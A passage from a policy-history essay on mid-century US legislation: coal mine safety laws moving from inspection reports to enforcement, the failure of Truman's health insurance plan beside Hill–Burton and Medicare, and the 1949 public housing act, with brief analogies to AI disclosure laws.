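Louis Fisher's encyclopedia article *Employment Act of 1946* notes that the 1978 act has no penalty or remedy if the government misses its goals. The government missed them by a wide margin. Overall unemployment averaged 9.6% in 1983, at the end of the five years, and prices rose by about 4% in 1988. The act also required the Federal Reserve to report to Congress twice a year on its plans. By 1996, few people paid attention to the figures, according to the Christian Science Monitor column *A Durable Economic Plank*.

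Congress has therefore never enacted the employment guarantee proposed in 1945. When it returned to the subject 32 years after the Employment Act, it added numerical targets and a second set of reports.

### Mine inspectors who could only recommend

In the decade before 1910, accidents killed more than 2,000 American coal miners a year. Congress responded by creating the Bureau of Mines to investigate the causes of these accidents. Regulation belonged to the states, and the founding law expressly denied the bureau's staff any right to inspect mines. The House Committee on Education and Labor's *House Report No. 91-563* (1969) later called this omission "glaring but deliberate".

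A series of explosions in 1940 led Congress to go further. The law of May 7, 1941 let federal inspectors enter coal mines, look for hazards, publish their findings and recommend improvements. The bureau's Forbes (1951) wrote in *IC 7625 Federal Coal-Mine Inspection* that the law contained no enforcement powers and that owners did not have to follow the recommendations. The law also did not let the bureau set safety standards.

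Coal mining killed 1,266 people in 1941 and 1,471 in 1942. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines* (1942) studied the disasters of 1940. After it had gone to the printer, an explosion that followed the same pattern killed 34 miners in Colorado in January 1942.

The figures are less clear on whether publicity made mines safer over the longer run. John O'Leary, the bureau's director in 1969, told the House committee that deaths per million hours worked fell from an average of 1.5 in 1932–41 to 1.2 in 1942–51. The improvement stopped in 1947. The reports may have contributed to the fall, but so may new machinery and wartime changes in the industry.

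### Centralia and a second reporting law

On March 25, 1947, an explosion at a coal mine in Centralia, Illinois, killed 111 men. State and federal inspectors had reported dangers there for years. The dust in the mine and the company's blasting methods violated both Illinois law and the federal mine safety code, according to the Mine Safety Training Repository.

The federal government was operating the mine. It had seized the coal mines in May 1946 to end a strike, and the safety code was part of its settlement with John L. Lewis's union. As the operator, the government could close a dangerous mine, which it could not do as an inspector. It used this power widely only after the explosion. In testimony on April 3, excerpted in Past Daily's *April 3, 1947*, Lewis remarked bitterly that Interior Secretary Julius Krug had now found 518 unsafe mines to shut. Centralia therefore suggests that legal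 authority would not have saved the miners unless someone was also willing to stop production.

Lewis gave the most striking figure on how often owners ignored the inspectors. *Centralia Mine Disaster* recounts that only two of the 3,345 mines inspected in 1946 fully complied with the code. Lewis was campaigning for Krug's removal at the time, but he attributed the count of two to the Bureau of Mines. A single minor violation was enough to keep a mine out of that count, so it does not show how many mines were about to explode.

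Congress answered the disaster with another reporting law. In August 1947 it adopted the first federal safety standards for bituminous coal and lignite mines and told inspectors to notify the owner and the state of any violation. The Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health* records that the law had no enforcement provisions and that the standards expired after a year. The law relied on the states to act and to report back. Of the 26 coal-mining states, 17 reported fully, two in part and seven not at all, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015).

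Even after 111 people died in a mine with a long record of violations, Congress required only disclosure. The Republican Congress that passed this law had enacted Taft–Hartley two months earlier and was unlikely to give federal officials power over employers.

### West Frankfort and the act of 1952

On December 21, 1951, another Illinois mine, Orient No. 2 at West Frankfort, exploded, killing 119 of the 257 men underground. Federal inspectors had spent 16 days at the mine in July and recommended safety changes, as they had after earlier visits.

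The Bureau of Mines' *Final Report on Major Explosion Disaster* concluded that gas had escaped from abandoned workings, that a spark from faulty electrical equipment had ignited it, and that coal dust had carried the flame through the mine. The standard protection was to cover the dust with crushed rock until at least 65% of the mixture could not burn. The mine fell short of this standard even in two areas that the explosion never reached, where only three of 20 samples met it.

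In a letter to Congress on January 22, 1952, Truman argued that most mine deaths could have been avoided if the Interior Department had been able to enforce its standards. Senator Matthew Neely of West Virginia and Representative Melvin Price of Illinois, both Democrats from coal states, sponsored bills to give it that power. Truman signed the Federal Coal Mine Safety Act on July 16, less than seven months after the explosion. Forbes (1955), in *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*, called the law a compromise and credited the two Illinois disasters with its passage.

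Inspectors could now order miners out of a mine in imminent danger, and an owner who disobeyed faced a civil penalty. Some standards became mandatory, but breaking one carried no fine. In his signing statement of July 16, 1952, Truman listed five faults:

- Mines with fewer than 15 workers underground were exempt.
- The act dealt only with explosions, fires, floods and accidents on the trains and hoists that carried miners. Major disasters from these causes accounted for about 7% of deaths over the previous 20 years.
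- Owners could keep some dangerous electrical equipment and poor ventilation systems for years.
- The rules on inspections and appeals were too complicated to enforce well.
- The powers went to the director of the Bureau of Mines instead of the secretary of the interior.

The exemptions for equipment and ventilation look especially bad given the findings that both had helped cause the West Frankfort explosion. Truman wrote that Congress had added the exemptions to spare the industry the expense.

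Congress limited the law to major disasters, which coal companies admitted were preventable, and left other deaths to the states. Cry Wolf Project's *Coal Mine Safety Act of 1952 Quotes* includes testimony from James Hyslop, president of the Hanna Coal Company. Hyslop attributed about 90% of deaths to ordinary accidents, in which the miner's own conduct usually played a role. The other 10% died in disasters, which he agreed were preventable and rarely the fault of an individual worker. Congress also exempted the small businesses most likely to complain about the cost, as it had with the minimum wage in 1949.

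Truman's fear about appeals seems to have been exaggerated. In the 17 years after 1952, the board that heard owners' appeals dealt with only 22 litigated cases. It upheld the bureau in whole or in part in 11 and reversed it in five, and the parties settled the other six. The number might be low because inspectors avoided orders that an owner would fight, but appeals did not stop enforcement.

### How the mine law got its penalties

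The act covered only major disasters, which were a small part of the problem, but it worked on those. Deaths in major disasters fell by about half after 1952, relative to the size of the industry, according to Walter Hickel, the secretary of the interior in 1969. He also told the House committee that the overall death rate had not improved since 1947.

O'Leary's testimony included the clearest evidence of what enforcement changed. The bureau still inspected mines against a voluntary code as well as the mandatory rules. Owners complied with virtually all of the mandatory rules. Average compliance with the voluntary code was about 65% at large mines, while among small mines it was 33% in one state and 7% in another. O'Leary was asking for more power and had reason to stress the contrast, and the voluntary rules may also have been harder to meet. Still, the gap is large, and the same inspectors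 measured compliance with both sets of rules.

Congress removed the exemption for small mines in 1966, after another disaster. President Johnson proposed a much stronger law in September 1968, and two months later an explosion near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. Miners were also demanding action on black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. President Nixon, a Republican, proposed a bill similar to Johnson's in March 1969 and signed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act on December 30.

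According to MSHA's *1969*, the act required four inspections a year at underground mines and two at surface mines. Every violation now carried a fine, and knowing and willful violations were crimes. The act strengthened the safety standards, added health standards, and provided benefits for miners disabled by black lung. The House committee regretted that Congress had for too long passed "piecemeal measures" without enough enforcement power.

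The table divides the period by the powers federal inspectors had. It leaves out 1952, when the rules changed midyear. The death counts come from MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, and the last column divides them by the number of miners.

| Years | Main federal powers | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 miners per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932–41 | Research; entry from May 1941 | 12,331 | 2.2 |
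| 1942–51 | Enter, publish and recommend | 10,426 | 2.2 |
| 1953–69 | Close mines in imminent danger of disaster | 5,516 | 1.6 |
| 1970–79 | Close mines and fine owners for any violation | 1,547 | 0.8 |

The first two rows show almost no change per miner, but the rate per hour fell, presumably because miners worked longer hours in the 1940s. The fall in the third row is also misleading as evidence for the 1952 act, because the rate had already fallen to 1.4 in 1949–51.

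The drop after 1969 is more impressive. The death rate halved after inspectors gained the power to issue fines, though surface mining, which is safer, was also growing, and the figures include office workers from 1973. The government also had trouble implementing the new law. By 1971 the GAO, Congress's auditor, had published *Problems in Implementation of the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act*.

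### Why only the mine law grew

It took 11 years for coal inspectors to go from publishing hazards to closing mines, and more than 28 years for every violation to carry a fine. Coal mining killed 16,490 people from 1942 through 1969, though no law would have prevented all of those deaths. If the death rate of the 1970s had applied during the last stage of the delay, from 1953 to 1969, roughly 2,900 fewer miners would have died. That estimate is probably too high, since some of the later improvement came from changes in how companies mined coal.

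Supporters of reporting duties often argue that reports create a record that later laws can use, and the coal case supports this argument. Congress built the 1952 act on the 1941 inspection law, keeping that law as the first title and adding enforcement powers as a second. Truman could point to "repeated and unheeded warnings" because inspectors had written the warnings down. In 1969 O'Leary could compare mandatory and voluntary rules because the bureau had spent years checking both.

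But the inspection record alone did not move Congress. Each expansion of the coal laws followed a disaster, and in 1947 even a well-documented disaster led only to more disclosure. The record probably mattered most in shaping what Congress did once public anger had made some law likely. Sponsors could use inspectors' reports to show which warnings owners had ignored and propose making the rules behind them binding. Without the reports, Congress might have ordered another study instead.

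Sponsors had no equally simple way to build on the annual economic report. A mine report named an owner, a hazard and a remedy, so a later Congress could add a penalty to an existing rule. The economic report could show that unemployment was too high, but no single company had broken a rule. The duty to fix it would have fallen on the president and Congress, and Congress would have had to commit federal money in advance. Members had refused to do that in 1945, and the report gave them no new reason to agree.

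The miners also had a union that could shut down the industry, and mine disasters and black lung gave it causes that the public understood. Unemployed people had no comparable organization, and for three decades there were fairly few of them. When unemployment became a serious problem again, inflation was also high, which made a promise of unlimited federal spending still harder to pass.

What a report contains therefore matters a great deal if its supporters hope for enforcement later. If the coal case is any guide to the AI disclosure laws of California and New York, the most useful reports will identify a company, a specific practice and a standard that the practice fails to meet. The case is also relevant to opponents, because a coal owner who fought the 1941 law as a first step toward federal control would have been right, but would have had 11 years before a federal inspector could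 close a mine.

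## Health: hospital money passed, national insurance did not

Doctors held off federal health insurance for longer than coal owners had held off safety enforcement, while Congress spent freely on the hospitals and medical research that doctors wanted. Truman had asked for all three in his health message of November 1945, so the comparison is between parts of a single package.

| Part of the 1945 message | Under Truman | Later |
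|---|---|---|
| Hospital construction | Hill–Burton Act of 1946, enlarged in 1949 | Grants continued into the 1970s |
| Public health, maternal and child care | Larger grants to existing state programs | Grants continued |
| Medical education and research | New research institutes, but no general aid to medical schools | Aid to medical schools from 1963 |
| Compulsory health insurance | No floor vote in either house | Medicare, for people aged 65 and over, in 1965 |
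| Insurance against lost wages | Cash aid for poor disabled people in 1950 | Disability insurance from age 50, in 1956 |

In his 1947 *Special Message to the Congress on Health and Disability Insurance*, Truman called national health insurance the "heart" of his five-part program.

### The insurance bill

Americans spent about 4% of national income on health, which Truman thought the country could easily afford. But each family had to pay its own bills, so a serious illness could cost it far more than the average. The Social Security Administration's *A National Health Program* (1945) proposed a national fund that everyone who worked would pay into. The fund would pay for medical, hospital, nursing and laboratory care for workers and their dependents, and public agencies would pay the premiums of the poor.

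Truman put the total cost at about 4% of earnings, counting only the first $3,600 a year. That is $100 for someone earning $2,500, and $144 for anyone earning $3,600 or more. He left Congress to decide how to split the cost between premiums and general taxes.

Contributions to the insurance plan were compulsory, but patients could choose their doctors or pay for care outside the system. Doctors could refuse patients or decline to take part. Truman therefore denied that the plan was "socialized medicine," which he said meant that all doctors work for the government.

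The sponsors of the Wagner–Murray–Dingell bill were Senator Robert Wagner of New York, Senator James Murray of Montana (also a sponsor of the Full Employment Bill), and Representative John Dingell of Michigan. Their first version, in June 1943, would also have rewritten much of Social Security, and it died in committee. According to the Social Security Administration's *The Evolution of Medicare*, the redrafted bill of November 1945 was the first general health insurance plan that an administration had officially sent to Congress.

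No version of the national insurance bill reached a floor vote in either house. The earliest versions went to the two tax-writing committees, House Ways and Means and Senate Finance, and stayed there. Sponsors then tried other committees, including the Senate Committee on Education and Labor, which Murray chaired. It held hearings in 1946, but they were bitter and probably did the bill more harm than good. Supporters could not get a hearing in Ways and Means that year. The bill failed in committee again in 1949, when Democrats controlled both houses.

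Congress came closest to voting on national health insurance that year, when it rejected a proposal to turn the Federal Security Agency, which ran Social Security, into a cabinet department. The proposal would have promoted the agency's head, Oscar Ewing, who was the administration's chief advocate of health insurance.

One possible compromise was a 1946 proposal by Robert Taft and two other Republican senators for about $200 million in federal grants to help states buy private insurance for people who could not afford medical care. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' organization, responded favorably. The administration opposed the proposal, partly because it thought a program for the poor might delay one for everybody. As in the bargaining model, supporters of national insurance held out for the larger gain and got neither program for 14 years.

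### What the doctors' campaign did

Truman's unexpected victory in 1948 alarmed the American Medical Association (AMA). That December it charged each member $25 to resist "the enslavement of the medical profession," and it built a $4.5 million fund. It hired Clem Whitaker and Leone Baxter, a married couple whose public relations firm had helped defeat a state health insurance plan in California.

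The campaign had doctors hand pamphlets to their patients and ask local clubs to pass resolutions against the bill. By the end of its first year, 1,829 organizations had endorsed the AMA's position, including the American Bar Association and the American Legion. The Committee for the Nation's Health, the main group supporting the bill, took in $104,000 in 1949.

Shortly before the 1950 election, the AMA spent another $1.1 million on advertisements in 11,000 newspapers and 30 magazines and on 1,000 radio stations. Businesses paid for matching advertisements. The Social Security Administration estimates that they spent $2 million, while Alsan and Neberai, in *Why Doesn't the United States Have National Health Insurance?*, estimate $19 million.

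Alsan and Neberai also estimated the campaign's effect by comparing places where it was more and less intense. An increase of one standard deviation, or about one more pamphlet or advertisement for every ten people, lowered support for national insurance by six percentage points. It also accounted for about 20% of the growth in private insurance enrollment, or 14 million people. These estimates assume that opinion in the heavily targeted places was not already changing for other reasons. In Gallup's national polls, support for government health insurance also fell, though less than one might expect, from 59% in 1943 to 51% in late 1949.

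The AMA's campaign can't explain the earlier defeats, because the bill had been stuck in committee for five years before the campaign began. Even in 1949 the bill lacked a clear majority, so passing it was already difficult, and the AMA probably made it impossible. In 1950 the AMA campaigned against several supporters of the bill who lost their seats, including Senators Claude Pepper of Florida and Elbert Thomas of Utah. Other issues mattered at least as much in some of these races, but doctors claimed credit for the defeats, and politicians noticed.

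Mary Lasker, a wealthy campaigner for medical research, recalled in an interview for Columbia University that the AMA had helped defeat Scott Lucas of Illinois, the Senate majority leader, although he had always denied any interest in the plan. After that, she said, the bill's sponsors did not really press for hearings. Truman left the proposal out of his 1952 State of the Union address.

### Why hospital construction passed

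About 1,200 counties, with 15 million people, had either no local hospital or none that met minimum professional standards. Senators Lister Hill, an Alabama Democrat, and Harold Burton, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill in January 1945 to help states build hospitals. Truman signed it on August 13, 1946.

Sources disagree about whether the act began as part of the insurance bill. The Social Security Administration's history describes it as one title of the original Wagner–Murray–Dingell bill, "lifted almost intact." But the same history's list of what the 1943 bill contained doesn't include hospital construction, and Hill and Burton introduced their bill ten months before Truman's message. The Catholic Health Association's *The Hospital Survey and Construction Act* credits the associations of private nonprofit hospitals with conceiving the act, which fits the dates better. If that account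 is right, Truman added a bill that already had strong backers to his package, and its success is weaker evidence that breaking up a package works.

The U.S. Congress authorized $75 million a year for five years, plus $3 million for states to survey what they needed. Each state's share depended on its population multiplied by the square of an "allotment percentage":

*allotment percentage = 100 − 50 × (state income per person ÷ national income per person)*

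The percentage could not go above 75 or below 33⅓. Squaring it tilted the money strongly toward poor states.

| State income per person, compared with the nation | Allotment percentage | Grant per person, compared with an average state |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 75 | 2.25 |
| Equal | 50 | 1.00 |
| One-third higher or more | 33⅓ | 0.44 |

A state as poor as Mississippi, where incomes were roughly half the national average, would get about five times as much hospital money per person as the richest states. Most of the poorest states were in the South, and Southern Democrats held many of the votes that Truman's other proposals lacked.

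The act also left control with the states, so doctors who feared federal control of medicine had little to object to. A state agency surveyed the state's hospitals, drew up a building plan and ranked the projects by need. The surgeon general, the head of the federal Public Health Service, had to approve any plan that met the law's conditions. States set their own minimum standards for running the hospitals, and federal officials could not control a hospital's staff or operation unless the act specifically allowed it.

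Another section barred racial discrimination but allowed "separate hospital facilities" if the state plan provided equally good care for each group. Southern members could therefore accept the money without endangering segregation. *Can federal policy help overcome systemically reinforced racial inequities in social determinants* notes that the government did not actively enforce the requirement of similar quality.

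The exception lasted until the 1960s. George Simkins, a Black dentist in Greensboro, North Carolina, and several doctors and patients sued two segregated hospitals that had taken Hill–Burton money. In November 1963 a federal appeals court ruled for them 3–2, as *Conditions of Participation* recounts. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 then banned discrimination in federally funded programs nationwide.

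The act also required hospitals to provide a "reasonable volume" of care to people who could not pay, unless this was not financially feasible. This was a small commitment to access to care, and hospitals could easily claim the exception.

*The Government Built It, and the Private Sector Came* describes Hill–Burton as Truman's "consolation prize" for losing national insurance, but the most serious attempt to pass insurance came three years later. Truman did not think hospitals were a substitute for insurance. In 1945 he warned that federal aid for building them would be "futile" unless people had the money to use them.

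### More money for hospitals and research

In April 1949 Truman told Congress there was no longer "any substantial difference of opinion" about most of his health recommendations, according to the Truman Library. Congress enacted more hospital money but not national health insurance, although a Senate subcommittee had considered both in the same three days of hearings that May, recorded in the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Hospital Survey and Construction (Hill-Burton) Act Amendments* (1949).

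In October 1949 Congress doubled the annual authorization to $150 million and extended the program to 1955. It also let states raise the federal share of a project from one-third to as much as two-thirds. Under the original rule, poor communities could get a generous allotment only if they found $2 for every federal dollar.

Fiscal 1950 was the only year for which Congress appropriated the full $150 million it had promised, according to the U.S. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Health Facilities* (1954). Even so, by January 1954 the program had committed $600 million of federal money to 2,200 projects with 106,000 beds. The department estimated that the country still needed more than 500,000 additional beds. By 1971 the program had helped create nearly half a million beds, at a federal cost of $3.7 billion, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Hill-Burton Act*.

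Medical research had even fewer opponents. The National Mental Health Act of 1946 paid for research, training and state services, and it led to the National Institute of Mental Health. The Republican 80th Congress created institutes for heart disease and dental research in 1948. A 1950 law added two more, one for neurological disease and blindness and one for arthritis and metabolic disease. The budget of the National Institutes of Health grew from about $3 million in fiscal 1945 to about $50 million in fiscal 1950. Congress also created the National Science Foundation in 1950, after a much longer fight.

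Research grants funded universities and gave patients hope without restricting how doctors practiced or what they charged. They also had effective advocates. Lasker told the Columbia University interviewer that Lister Hill, who later ran the Senate subcommittee on health spending, had changed the course of federal research funding. Before a 1956 hearing, she and an ally gave him questions to ask the witnesses.

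Federal money did not always win doctors over. In 1949 the Senate passed a bill to help medical schools pay their costs, but the AMA opposed it and the House never passed it. Doctors worried that federal money would bring federal influence over medical training, and more graduates would also have meant more competition. Although the bill was narrow and mostly about money, the AMA blocked it for the same reasons it opposed insurance.

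### The Social Security Amendments of 1950

The largest social welfare law of Truman's presidency passed almost without opposition. The Social Security Administration's *Vote Tallies* record one vote against it in the House and two in the Senate, all from Republicans.

The 1950 amendments added about 10 million workers to Social Security, including many self-employed people and regularly employed farm and household workers, but not self-employed doctors. The law also raised pensions by about 77% on average. Congress had not increased them since 1939, and prices had risen by more than two-thirds. As with the minimum wage, inflation had made even conservatives willing to accept a large increase. The program was also familiar, and workers already paid for it through a payroll tax.

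Congress still removed the part that doctors disliked most. The House had voted in 1949 to insure workers against permanent disability, but the AMA objected that deciding who was disabled might let the government interfere with doctors' judgment. The final law dropped the insurance and instead helped states give cash to poor people with disabilities.

Under another provision, which attracted much less attention, the federal government would share the cost when states paid doctors and hospitals directly for treating people on public assistance. Previously, it had mainly helped pay for cash grants to the recipients. Almost everyone supported the law, and these direct "vendor payments" gave the federal government a small, permanent role in paying medical bills.

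### From everyone to the elderly

After the 1950 election, Ewing began to look for a replacement for the Wagner–Murray–Dingell bill. The Social Security Administration's *The Fourth Round* describes a memorandum that I. S. Falk, the head of the agency's research bureau, sent him that December. Falk proposed health insurance only for people who already received Social Security benefits, most of whom were elderly.

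Limiting the plan to the elderly was a deliberate retreat from national health insurance. The narrower plan would cost far less, establish the principle of government health insurance and give officials experience in running it. It would also cover a group that private insurance had largely left out. Of the country's roughly 12 million elderly people in 1950, two-thirds had incomes below $1,000 a year and only one in eight had health insurance.

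Ewing announced the idea in the summer of 1951. Murray, Dingell and two others introduced bills in April 1952, but Truman did not endorse them. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, opposed health insurance under Social Security, and the idea made little progress for several years.

Disability insurance passed first. In 1956 supporters proposed cash benefits for workers aged 50 and over who were totally and permanently disabled. The measure paid no medical bills, and doctors would decide who qualified, but the AMA still fought it. Both sides treated it as a test of strength for health insurance. The Senate approved it by 47 votes to 45, the AMA's first important defeat in this dispute.

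The next year Representative Aime Forand of Rhode Island introduced a new bill for the elderly, with strong support from the AFL-CIO, the main union federation. Ways and Means rejected it by 17 votes to 8 in 1960. To relieve the pressure, the committee's chairman, Wilbur Mills of Arkansas, worked with the AMA on an alternative that expanded the vendor payments of 1950. It would let states use federal money to pay the medical bills of elderly people who were not on welfare but could not afford care. The Senate defeated an amendment for insurance under Social Security by 51 to 44, then passed the alternative, which became the Kerr–Mills Act, by 91 to 2.

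Opponents hoped that Kerr–Mills would make a larger program unnecessary, and it might have if it had worked better. After 18 months, only slightly more than half the states had started programs, and they had helped 88,000 elderly people. After three years, five states were receiving 83% of the federal money. Supporters of insurance could now argue that Congress had tried an alternative and that it had left people out.

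The insurance plan, by then known as Medicare, still lost in the Senate by 52 to 48 in 1962. It passed there in September 1964 by 49 to 44, as an amendment to a House bill that raised Social Security pensions. Opponents had set the pension increase high enough to take the payroll tax to 10%. Many members regarded that as the limit, so the increase would have left no room for a health tax. President Lyndon Johnson decided to let the popular pension increase die rather than accept it without Medicare.

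The gamble succeeded because of the election that followed. Democrats won 295 House seats and 68 Senate seats, and three Medicare opponents on Ways and Means lost. Mills, who had been the main obstacle, took charge of the bill and made it larger. He combined hospital insurance under Social Security, voluntary insurance for doctors' bills (taken from a Republican proposal), and an expanded Kerr–Mills, which became Medicaid, the program for the poor. The AMA accidentally helped by advertising that its own alternative would cover more than Medicare, which encouraged the committee to add benefits.

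The House passed the bill by 313 to 115 and the Senate by 68 to 21. Johnson signed it on July 30, 1965, in Independence, Missouri, with Truman beside him (Markel, 2014, *69 years ago, a president pitches his idea for national health care*).

### Stepping stones or substitutes?

In *The Politics of Medicare*, the political scientist Theodore Marmor treated the plan for the elderly as a strategy of incremental reform. Its designers chose a sympathetic group, limited the benefit, and attached the plan to a program the public already trusted. Many of them expected Congress to cover other groups later.

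The earlier laws helped. Vendor payments led to Kerr–Mills, which led to Medicaid. The 1950 amendments may have mattered even more. Until 1951, more elderly people received public assistance than Social Security pensions, so health insurance through Social Security would have missed most of the people it was for. By 1965 it could reach nearly all of them. But none of these laws gave Medicare a majority in the House, and it is hard to say when Medicare would have passed without the 1964 landslide.

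Jacob Hacker, another political scientist, gives a less encouraging account in *The Divided Welfare State*. Private insurance spread through workplaces while the public plan stalled. Insured workers then had less reason to want a government program, and employers and insurers gained an interest in keeping private coverage. The sociologist Paul Starr later called the result a "policy trap", a system that protected enough people and paid enough companies to be very difficult to replace.

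The timing fits this account well. About a quarter of Americans had health insurance in 1946, and by 1950 about 60% had at least basic hospital coverage, though that coverage typically paid less than 20% of a person's total medical bills. Unions put less effort into the national plan as they won insurance from employers. The AMA had intended something like this. Whitaker told its members in 1949 that the long-term aim was to "put a permanent stop to the agitation" for compulsory insurance, and that the most important step was to enroll people in private plans. In AI policy, the nearest equivalent would be voluntary safety commitments good enough to make a law seem unnecessary.

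The case against Hill–Burton is weaker. New hospitals made private insurance more useful, and private insurance supplied much of the purchasing power that Truman had thought only a national plan could provide. But hospitals also had to treat elderly patients who could not pay, and by 1962 the American Hospital Association had broken with the AMA and declared that federal help for the elderly was necessary. Hill–Burton money therefore strengthened the hospitals, which first made national insurance less urgent and later helped the case for Medicare.

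Private insurance reduced the pressure for a universal plan much more than any of the small federal laws did. It worked for people with steady jobs but not for the elderly, and Congress eventually created Medicare for the elderly. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare to people who had received disability insurance for two years and to most patients with kidney failure, but it has never extended the program to working-age people in general.

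## Public housing: passed in 1949, then cut back through the budget

Public housing got much further than national health insurance. In July 1949 Congress approved 810,000 low-rent homes over six years, as part of a broad housing act that builders and lenders had fought for most of the decade. When the six years ended, local authorities had finished only about a quarter of the homes, partly because Congress had limited how many they could start each year.

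### The bill from 1945 to 1948

The bill's sponsors came from all three main groups in Congress. Robert Wagner was a Northern Democrat, Allen Ellender of Louisiana a Southern Democrat, and Robert Taft a conservative Republican. Taft opposed most of Truman's program, but according to his biographer James T. Patterson, he supported government aid for housing because he saw no other way to provide it.

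The Senate passed the bill in 1946, but it never got out of committee in the House. In *Remarks at the 21st Annual Banquet of the National Housing Conference*, Truman (1952) blamed the committee's Republicans. But Democrats controlled the House in 1946, so some of the committee's Democrats must also have opposed the bill, or at least failed to help it.

After Republicans won Congress that November, the Wagner–Ellender–Taft bill became the Taft–Ellender–Wagner bill. The Senate passed it again on April 22, 1948. This time the House committee approved the main provisions, but the Republican leaders refused to let the full House vote on them.

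Republicans then endorsed housing legislation in their 1948 platform, and Truman called Congress back in July to test that commitment. Muller (1970), in *President Truman Versus the Eightieth Congress*, concluded that the special session was mainly a campaign tactic and a poor way to pass laws. Taft asked the Senate to reject the bill that carried his name. He may have thought the House would never pass it, but a housing law in August would also have helped Truman's reelection campaign. For that reason, a sponsor from the other party is probably least reliable just before an election.

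Congress instead passed a narrower law that expanded federal mortgage insurance for rental housing and made credit easier for builders of prefabricated homes. It left out public housing, slum clearance and farm housing, as Truman complained in *Statement by the President Upon Approving the Housing Act* (1948). He signed it anyway because it would be "of some help."

The narrow law could have stopped the broad bill by giving the housing industry much of what it wanted, but the broad bill passed 11 months later.

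### How the bill passed in 1949

The 1948 election made the largest difference. Truman had campaigned against Congress's failure to pass the housing bill, and von Hoffman (2012), in *History Lessons for Today’s Housing Policy*, links the bill's passage to Truman's surprise victory. Democrats also regained control of the committees and the House floor.

Taft sponsored the bill again, and on April 21, 1949 the Senate passed it 57 to 13. The majority included 24 of the 35 Republicans who voted. With so much support from the minority party, a filibuster was never a serious threat.

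In the House, the Rules Committee was reluctant to release the bill. But Brent Spence of Kentucky, who chaired the Banking and Currency Committee, could now bypass the Rules Committee under the 21-day rule, and that threat was enough to get the bill released.

On June 29 the House voted 209 to 204 against striking public housing from the bill. Three switched votes would have removed the program, even though Democrats had 92 more seats than Republicans. The House then passed the bill by 227 to 186, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 81st Congress > House > Vote 62*.

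At least 18 members who voted for the final bill had not voted to keep public housing in it. Some of them presumably disliked public housing but wanted the rest of the bill enough to accept it. The bill therefore passed comfortably even though public housing, its most disputed part, had barely survived.

The House bill authorized 1,050,000 public housing units. The final act used the Senate's figure of 810,000, or 135,000 a year.

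### Which parts had support outside Congress

City leaders and the real estate industry both wanted federal money for slum clearance. A city would buy and clear a slum, then sell the land for redevelopment, usually at a loss, and the federal government would cover two-thirds of that loss. In a hypothetical case where a city spent $3 million on a site and sold it for $1.2 million, the federal government would pay $1.2 million of the $1.8 million loss, and a developer would get a cleared site for much less than the city had spent on it.

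The act also extended federal mortgage insurance, which helped builders sell houses and protected lenders if buyers defaulted. It offered farmers housing loans and a few grants, which made the bill more attractive to rural members of Congress.

Mayors, unions, veterans' groups and several religious organizations supported public housing. The main trade associations for home builders and for savings and loan companies, which made many home mortgages, opposed it because they feared competition from the government. Private contractors would still build the homes, however, and private investors would buy the bonds that paid for them. The bill also tried to limit competition by reserving the homes for families whose incomes were at least 20% below what they needed to rent adequate private housing.

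The two sides also disagreed about the cost. The Truman Library (1949) holds a letter to the Speaker of the House in which Truman put the cost of the House bill at about $10 billion over 30 years. The real estate lobby said $20 billion. Most of the difference came from how each side counted:

- The bill allowed subsidies of up to $400 million a year for 40 years, or $16 billion. Truman expected $300–320 million a year for about 30 years, or $9–10 billion.
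- The lobby included $2.75 billion in loans, which the borrowers were supposed to repay.

The lobby's figure was therefore close to the most the bill could commit, counting loans as spending, while Truman's was a forecast. By either figure, public housing was by far the most expensive part of the bill, and the grants for slum clearance came to only $500 million.

### The amendment against segregation

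John Bricker, an Ohio Republican whom Time called "beloved by the real-estate lobby," proposed to ban racial segregation and discrimination in public housing. The Senate banking committee had already rejected the idea by 9 votes to 2, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Senate Body Defeats Proposal to Bar Racial Discrimination in Public Housing*.

Bricker's other proposals suggest that he mainly wanted to defeat the bill. On the day the Senate passed it, he moved to remove the low-income and farm housing programs and lost 58 to 19, according to Voteview's *81st Congress > Senate > Vote 66*.

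The segregation ban was a more dangerous amendment because liberals agreed with it. If it passed with their votes, Southern Democrats would turn against the whole bill, and conservative Republicans could then join them to defeat it. Paul Douglas of Illinois, a strong supporter of civil rights, argued that the ban would kill the bill and that Black families would gain more from the housing than from the ban. Most liberals accepted this argument, and the Senate voted the amendment down.

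They were probably right about the votes. Public housing survived by only five votes in the House, so it could not have lost many Southern members and still passed. But as a result, federal money paid for segregated projects. PRRAC's *The Last And Most Difficult Barrier* describes how Frank Horne and other race relations advisers inside the federal housing agency objected to subsidizing them. Their protests slowed some projects but did not stop them, and the first projects under the act went ahead in cities including Chicago, Detroit, Baltimore and Birmingham.

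### How Congress limited construction

Leon Keyserling, the Wagner aide who drafted the original public housing law of 1937, had tried to protect the program from the annual budget. A local housing authority borrowed money to build and signed a long contract with the federal government, which then paid a fixed contribution every year, for up to 60 years, to make up for the low rents. According to the U.S. House of Representatives chronology of housing laws, the law pledged the "faith of the United States" to these payments. Congress could hardly refuse the money later without breaking its contracts.

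Von Hoffman credits these contracts with protecting public housing from conservative Congresses. They protected homes already under contract but not homes that had not yet been started, which in 1949 were nearly all of the 810,000.

Opponents used the annual appropriations bill for independent agencies to limit the program. In May 1951 the House added a clause that allowed only 5,000 public housing starts in the next fiscal year and 50,000 in each later year. In a letter to the Senate, Truman protested that this amounted to repealing the program, and noted that cities had already bought sites for nearly 63,000 of the homes they planned to start that year (Truman Library, 1951).

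The final bill allowed 50,000 starts in fiscal 1952 and dropped the limits for later years. But the House voted for 5,000 again in 1952, and supporters had to turn to the Senate a second time.

| Fiscal year | Annual rate in the 1949 act | President's request | Limit enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 135,000 | 75,000 | 50,000 |
| 1953 | 135,000 | 75,000 | 35,000 |
| 1954 | 135,000 | 35,000 | 20,000 |

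Over the three years, Congress allowed 105,000 starts, about a quarter of the 405,000 in the original schedule.

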